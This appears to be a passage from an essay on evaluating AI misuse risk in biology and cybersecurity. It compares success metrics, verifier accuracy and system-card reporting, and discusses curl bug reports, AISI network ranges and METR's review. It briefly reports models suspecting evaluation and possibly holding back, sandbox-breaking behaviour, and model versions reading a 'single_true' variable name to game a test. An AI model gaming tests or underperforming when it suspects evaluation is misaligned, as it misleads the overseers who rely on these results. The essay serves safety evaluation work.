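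Someone reading the 36 reports in random order would need to check about four on average to find a true one. If each takes an hour to check, that is half a day's work for an expert. Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, and it found the known flaw in only one of 100 runs. But while reading the other outputs, he found a report of a similar flaw that he hadn't known about. He puts the ratio of signal to noise in this test at about 1 to 50. With one true report among 50 false ones, a reader would need to check 26 on average to find it.

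Heelan had much of the knowledge needed to pick out the correct output. He chose the code, told o3 what type of flaw to look for, and had just studied a very similar one. A novice with the same outputs might not have noticed the new report. Heelan wrote in reply to a reader that it wouldn't matter if 99% of the output were nonsense, as long as some mechanism could verify the results. A program that reliably tested each reported flaw would make this case similar to capture the flag.

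A newer model's own verdict doesn't necessarily show which outputs are correct. In *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Tsai quotes the lead developer of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, on a report that Anthropic's Mythos model produced about curl's code. The report listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the curl team agreed with one, judged three to be false positives and classed the last as an ordinary bug. Five findings are too few to estimate the model's precision, but they show that findings it labels "confirmed" still need to be checked.

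The curl project also shows how a person can leave selection to somebody else. It used to pay a reward, or bug bounty, for reports of real vulnerabilities. Someone who couldn't tell true reports from false ones could submit them all with almost no effort per report and leave the maintainers to check each one. According to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*, the project once received seven submissions in 16 hours. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability. Curl's creator complains in *The end of the curl bug-bounty program* (Stenberg, 2026) that false reports sometimes take a long time to debunk.

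This wouldn't work for a misuser who wants to exploit a flaw, because reporting it gives the maintainers a chance to fix it. But the misuser's task is easier than the maintainers' in one respect, because a misuser can ignore most true reports and stop after finding one they can use, whereas maintainers who skip a report may leave a dangerous flaw in place.

The quality of reports may have improved during 2026. According to the blog clawdbytes (2026), after curl resumed taking reports through HackerOne in March, it received them at twice the 2025 rate, and the share that were real vulnerabilities recovered to about 15% or more. Possible explanations include better models and the end of the payments, which may have discouraged people from submitting whatever a model produced. At 15%, the maintainers would still check nearly seven reports for each real vulnerability.

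### Where the averages mislead

The table compares the cases by how a misuser could check an output and what each failure reveals or costs.

| | Biology questions | Reports of software flaws | Challenges in a sandbox | Live networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Signal** | An expert's judgement or a laboratory result | An expert's reading or a working demonstration | The captured flag | The access gained |
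| **Cost per check** | An expert's time, or days to weeks of laboratory work | Often minutes to hours of an expert's time | Almost nothing | Little to recognise success, but a failed attempt may close off the target |
| **Feedback after a failure** | Often unclear whether the answer or its execution was wrong | May show which claim in the report was wrong | Immediate, and the attacker can start again | Often immediate, but the target may have changed |
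| **Visibility** | Low when asking a model, higher when consulting people or buying materials | Low if the attacker keeps the reports private | Low | Every attempt may raise an alarm |

In biology, an average over separate questions can make a long procedure look much easier than it is. Suppose a novice picks the right answer 95% of the time on nine steps but only 10% of the time on the tenth, which no textbook covers. Their average is 86.5%, but they get all ten steps right only about 6% of the time. An evaluator should report separately the steps that are hardest to check, and find out whether the procedure can work without them.

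The pooled estimate from the laboratory trial has a related problem. Its ratio of 1.42 for a typical task can't simply be multiplied across a sequence of three tasks, because the tasks differ and the same person attempts all of them. Multiplying would give a ratio of nearly three, but the researchers' model puts the ratio for the core sequence at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

In capture-the-flag tests, the number of attempts needed to reach a high average solve rate can greatly overstate what an attacker needs. Suppose a model solves half the challenges 30% of the time and the other half 0.2% of the time. Solving 75% of the whole set takes about 350 attempts per challenge, although each challenge in the easier half takes only about three on average. A figure like 367 attempts therefore doesn't fit an attacker who can choose the easy targets among many systems, or one who needs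 a particular system that the model may almost never break.

Average progress on a range is also hard to interpret. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in AISI's first test. Three of the ten attempts finished, so the other seven averaged about 18 steps. Whether 18 steps would have harmed a real company depends on what access they gave the attacker, so an evaluator should report how often the model reached each important stage.

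The precision of software flaw reports depends on how common flaws are in the code. Heelan's test used code he knew contained a flaw. Suppose a misuser runs o3 100 times on each of ten pieces of code, only one of which has a flaw that o3 can find, and gets 28 false reports from each. The misuser would have eight true reports and 280 false ones, so precision would fall from 22% to about 3%. An evaluator who measures precision only on code with known flaws will underestimate how much checking a misuser would have to do on new code.

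## Reporting the result and judging a safety claim

Suppose a developer promises stronger safeguards for any model that would lead a novice to act on a correct output in at least 40 of 100 dangerous tasks. The evaluator finds that the model never succeeds on 40 of the tasks, succeeds 5% of the time on another 40, and succeeds 50% of the time on the remaining 20. Whether the model stays under the limit depends on what the evaluator assumes about the novice.

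### One evaluation from start to finish

The assumed novice can draw 50 outputs for each task. They have $10,000 per task and a trial costs $6,000, so they can act on only one output. The evaluator calculates the success rate for each group of tasks, using the formulas from earlier sections, then averages over all 100 tasks. The table also shows three cases for comparison: someone with no check, someone who can afford three trials, and someone who always recognises a correct output.

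| What the person can do | 40 tasks at 0% | 40 tasks at 5% | 20 tasks at 50% | All 100 tasks | Under 40%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one output blindly | 0% | 5% | 50% | 12.0% | Yes |
| Try three outputs, with no check | 0% | 14.3% | 87.5% | 23.2% | Yes |
| Check 50 outputs (90% true accepts, 10% false accepts), try one | 0% | 32.1% | 90.0% | 30.9% | Yes |
| Check 50 outputs (90% true accepts, 1% false accepts), try one | 0% | 77.6% | 98.9% | 50.8% | No |
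| Recognise any correct output among 50 | 0% | 92.3% | 100% | 56.9% | No |

The two checks differ only in how often they accept a wrong output, and that difference alone takes the model from well under the limit to well over it. Nearly all of the change comes from the 40 tasks that the model gets right 5% of the time. On the 20 easier tasks, half the outputs are correct, so even the weaker check leads to a correct one 90% of the time.

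If the true-accept rate stays at 90%, success reaches 40% when the false-accept rate falls to about 4.2%, which makes the ratio of true-accept to false-accept rates about 21. Claiming that this model stays under the limit therefore means claiming that a novice can't get a check that accepts fewer than about one in 24 wrong outputs. A reader who knows the field can dispute that claim much more easily than the 30.9% figure alone.

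The weaker check also takes this model over the limit if the novice can act on two accepted outputs and can tell whether the first one worked, because success then rises from 30.9% to 41.3%. A fall in the price of a trial from $6,000 to $5,000 would therefore put the model over the limit even if the model and the check stayed the same. Without a check, the novice would need 14 trials to reach that point.

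An evaluator who had drawn only ten outputs per task would have missed that a novice with the better check reaches 40% success at 17 outputs. Any-of-10 success is 36.0%, so no check could have brought someone who picks one of the ten to 40%. Putting the average success rate of 12% into the formula, instead of calculating task by task, has the opposite effect and overstates the risk, giving 55% for the weaker check.

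If the 100 tasks are a random sample from a wider class, the 95% confidence interval is about 24% to 37% with the weaker check and 43% to 59% with the better one. The upper end stays under 40% only if the false-accept rate is above about 8%, rather than 4.2%. These intervals treat each task's success rate as known, so real intervals would be somewhat wider.

### What to put in the report

The table below fills in a report for this example, with the weaker check as the selector.

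| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumed actor | A novice working alone, with 50 outputs and $10,000 per task |
| Single-attempt success | 12.0% |
| Any-of-k success | 23.2% at k = 3, 36.0% at k = 10, 56.9% at k = 50 |
| Selector | A check with 90% true accepts and 10% false accepts, the strongest this novice is assumed to have |
| Selected success | 20.4% at k = 3, 28.0% at k = 10, 30.9% at k = 50 |
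| Trials | One, at $6,000 |
| Uncertainty | 24% to 37% for selected success at k = 50, for tasks of the same kind |
| Grader error | If the grader passed 0.5% of wrong outputs, single-attempt success would read 12.4% and any-of-50 success 66.5% |
| What would change the conclusion | A false-accept rate under 4.2% (8% after allowing for uncertainty), or a second trial |

The last row is the most important to require, because anyone who later learns of a better check can compare it with the stated rate without repeating the evaluation.

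The report should also include the number of correct outputs for each task, the baseline for uplift, how the evaluator scored refusals and cheating, and the prompts and sampling settings used. The evaluator may not be able to choose all of the sampling settings. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), for example, Anthropic tells developers to leave the temperature setting out of requests to Claude Fable 5.2. An evaluator who wants more varied outputs from that model has to vary the prompt.

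Another entry should cover signs that the model recognised the test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic thinks this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model held back whenever it suspected a test, all three success measures would be too low. Drawing more samples wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem, because every sample would come from the same test.

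### What OpenAI publishes

OpenAI and Anthropic publish their results in system cards, long documents that accompany a model's release. The metrics differ between fields and even between tests in the same field. The table shows the metrics used in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026).

| Field | What OpenAI reports | Attempts stated in the text | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, laboratory troubleshooting | Share of questions right, with and without counting refusals as right | None | Refusals can hide what a model is able to do |
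| Biology, design tasks | Mostly how well predictions match experimental results | None | Good predictions could reduce trial and error |
| Security, ExploitBench | Share of 16 capabilities shown in any attempt | 5 | The benchmark's intended scoring |
| Security, SRE-Bench | Pass@1 and pass@4 | 1 and 4 | None |
| Security, CyScenarioBench | Challenges solved at least once, and average success | None | None |
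| Resistance to jailbreaks | Share of cases in which the model withstands all n attacks | n varies | A larger attack budget makes a harder test |

OpenAI used to report some biology results as consensus@10, the score for the most common of ten answers. Its 2024 *GPT-4o* system card gave 69% by this measure on the test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. Astra's 63.33% on a test of the same name is reported without the number of attempts, so the lower figure is not evidence of a decline.

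OpenAI's treatment of refusals matters more. Astra scored 63.33% on the current 60-question test, which is 38 right answers. Counting refusals and evasive answers as right raises the score to 90.00%, or 54 questions, which implies that 16 answers were refusals or evasive and six were wrong. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra's biology capabilities for OpenAI, leaves refused questions out of its own scores. That method would give Astra 38 out of 44 on this test, or 86%. OpenAI's threshold is 80%, so Astra is below it if refusals count as wrong and above it if they are left out or count as right.

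OpenAI calls the adjusted score a conservative upper bound. That is right for refusals but not for repeated sampling, because a second attempt might have corrected some of the six wrong answers. OpenAI's jailbreak tests do assume a persistent attacker, and one success in n attempts counts against the model. But an attacker can usually see that a jailbreak has produced an answer without being able to tell whether the answer is right. The two kinds of test therefore cover different obstacles, and a misuser with a biology question has to get past both.

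The security results are more informative. On SRE-Bench, where a model has to work out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges within four attempts and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 68.7%. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists first-attempt scores of 88.0% for Astra and 55.9% for Sol. With three more attempts, Astra solved 93% of the challenges it had missed the first time, but Sol solved only 29% of those it had missed. If all the challenges had been equally hard for Sol, it would have solved 96% within four attempts.

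ExploitBench combines attempts more generously, crediting the model with every capability that any attempt demonstrates. If one attempt demonstrates five of the 16 capabilities and another demonstrates five different ones, the model gets credit for ten, although neither attempt demonstrated all ten. This suits an attacker who can combine the partial results, but the score isn't comparable with an ordinary pass@5.

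Some of OpenAI's biology tests come close to measuring selection. In one, Astra was given five candidate proteins, exactly one of which binds to a target, but wasn't told how many do. It scored 0.0%. Picking one at random would succeed 20% of the time, so the score probably reflects how the model handled not knowing the number, as well as its ability to rank the candidates. Some earlier versions of the model had worked out the number from a variable whose name included "single_true", which is partly why OpenAI is retiring the test. In another test, the model ranked variants of a virus shell by how well they would package DNA. Its rank correlation with the laboratory results was 0.528, against a threshold of 0.600. A misuser would care how many laboratory trials such a ranking saves, which a correlation alone doesn't show.

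OpenAI added a more direct test, Bio-Probe, in November. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the test, in which a model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. The answers come from 21 unpublished results that seven academics supplied. Bio-Probe measures a selection signal, but with a small sample. If each result supplied one hypothesis and a model was right about 15 of the 21, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from about 50% to 86%, which barely excludes guessing.

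### What Anthropic and the UK institute publish

Anthropic tested its November models by having people use them on a biology task and having graders score the submitted reports. thezvi quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. No report has scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, and 13 of the 16 participants in one scenario thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Each team decided what to submit, so these results are closer to selected success than a model's score on a question set is. But a feasibility score isn't a success rate, and participants' guesses about how they would have done without the model are a poor substitute for a control group.

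Anthropic also found that the model overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work and poorly judged the relative importance of technical details. A novice who asked the model to rank its own ideas might therefore get a misleading ranking.

Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. The article doesn't give the number of attempts per vulnerability or the number of false reports. Without the number of false reports, a reader can't estimate how many reports someone would have to check to find a real flaw.

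AISI reported a recent test more fully. It ran OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted attack route. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11, with an infrastructure fault cutting short its twelfth. AISI disclosed that a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. It put the median cost of a successful run at $168. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* adds that a median run took about 15 hours.

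Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a single-attempt rate from about 74% to 100%. At such rates, the choice among the three success measures hardly matters, because the first attempt usually works. The cost of a successful run is also easy to interpret, since there were no failures to pay for. If a model succeeded once in 20 runs, an attacker would also have to pay for the 19 failures.

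### METR's review of the gpt-oss study

In October 2025, METR published a review of the methods OpenAI used to estimate the worst-case risks of gpt-oss. OpenAI asked for recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR made 17, marking six as highly urgent. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve the post. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to an earlier draft, but it says its conclusions didn't change.

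One of the urgent recommendations was to provide inference-time scaling plots for both the biology and the cybersecurity evaluations. These plots show how scores change as the model gets more computation or more attempts. METR reports that OpenAI provided them for one evaluation, in a single figure of the published study, and counts the recommendation as implemented. That seems lenient, because Wallace and colleagues found that extra samples helped in security but not in biology, so a curve for one evaluation can't replace curves for the others. A score at only one value of k doesn't show whether performance has levelled off or is still rising.

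METR had also asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI answered that it decides through a holistic process. It later said it had internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, registered in advance, but it didn't share them. METR counts this recommendation as only partly addressed.

By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting an indicative threshold with each biology score. Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds for High, one only after OpenAI counted refusals as successes, and OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution. A reader can't tell what OpenAI would have decided if Astra had exceeded only two. thezvi makes the same complaint about Anthropic's biology assessment, which doesn't make clear what higher number would have triggered the next threshold. A selected-success figure has the same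 weakness unless the evaluator states the limit before measuring.

### Choosing between the cautious and the realistic figure

An evaluator can report any-of-k success and treat it as what a misuser would achieve. The evaluator then doesn't have to guess how well strangers check answers or run a study of novices, and the figure won't become outdated when someone builds a better check. If the figure is under the limit at the largest k the misuser could run, the evaluator can stop there, provided the misuser has to use one output unchanged.

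The figure is less useful when it is over the limit, as it often will be at large k. Each sample adds another chance of a lucky guess or a grading mistake, and a model that is right 5% of the time scores almost as high as one that is right 50% of the time. In the worked example, any-of-50 success on those two groups of tasks is 92% and 100%. If nearly every model exceeds the limit, people will be tempted to reduce k until the models pass, or to stop taking the limit seriously. The figure can also understate what someone could achieve by checking each step or combining outputs, so calling it "the worst case" can make a model seem safer than it is.

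Selected success is closer to the harm people worry about. It distinguishes a model whose correct answers are easy to recognise from one whose mistakes look just as convincing. It can also spare legitimate users from restrictions that would protect nobody. But it depends on the selector, and a developer who wants to release a model has a reason not to look hard for a good one. The developer could then claim that novices can't select correct answers because they did no better than chance in a small test.

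For most models, the evaluator should calculate any-of-k success first and rely on selected success only if any-of-k success is over the limit. In that case, the evaluator must use the strongest selector the assumed actor could get and report how accurate a check would have to be to reverse the conclusion. The choice between the two measures hardly matters for security tasks in which the attacker can see whether an attack worked.

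The judgment should also depend on how easily the developer can reverse the decision to release the model. A company that serves a model from its own computers can add safeguards when a better check appears, but it can't take back weights that people have downloaded. A claim about an open-weight model has to hold against checks that don't exist yet, so any-of-k success is the better figure for it, with k large enough to allow for someone who samples for months on their own machine. In the example, the 30.9% could reasonably justify offering the model through a monitored service, but it would be a weak reason to publish the weights.

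### When to measure again

Some events should prompt a new measurement even if the evaluator did everything right the first time:

- The developer releases a new version, trains the model further or gives it new tools.
- The developer changes the safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant, tested without the separate classifiers that screen for biological misuse, that rarely refused requests in a benchmark on evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every one.
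- Someone publishes a simulation, a reward model or a test set for the dangerous field, or a laboratory starts selling a cheaper test.
- The price of a trial falls far enough for the assumed actor to afford another one.
- Someone finds a flaw in the grader or a clue to the answers in the test, like the variable name in OpenAI's protein test.
- A correct output becomes public, or investigators learn that a real misuser succeeded in a way the evaluation had ruled out.
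- The weights leak, or the developer decides to release them.

A modest price cut makes little difference to the result. TecAdmin reports that Anthropic cut the price of Fable by a fifth between versions 5.1 and 5.2, so the same money buys a quarter more outputs. In the worked example, going from 50 outputs to 62 raises any-of-k success from 56.9% to 58.3%, while success with the weaker check stays at 30.9%. A tenfold cut would justify redoing the calculation for a misuser with a very accurate check, but it still wouldn't help one with the weaker check.

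New versions arrive faster than evaluators can run studies with people. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days later. In the laboratory trial with novices, the sessions alone took eight weeks, and SecureBio had 18 days between getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report. Evaluators can rerun the automated selectors on saved tasks within that time. They should treat the earlier novice result as out of date if selected success rises noticeably, or if the new model's wrong answers pass the checks less often than the old model's did. Until they can repeat the study, they should then use the best automated selector or an expert's picks.
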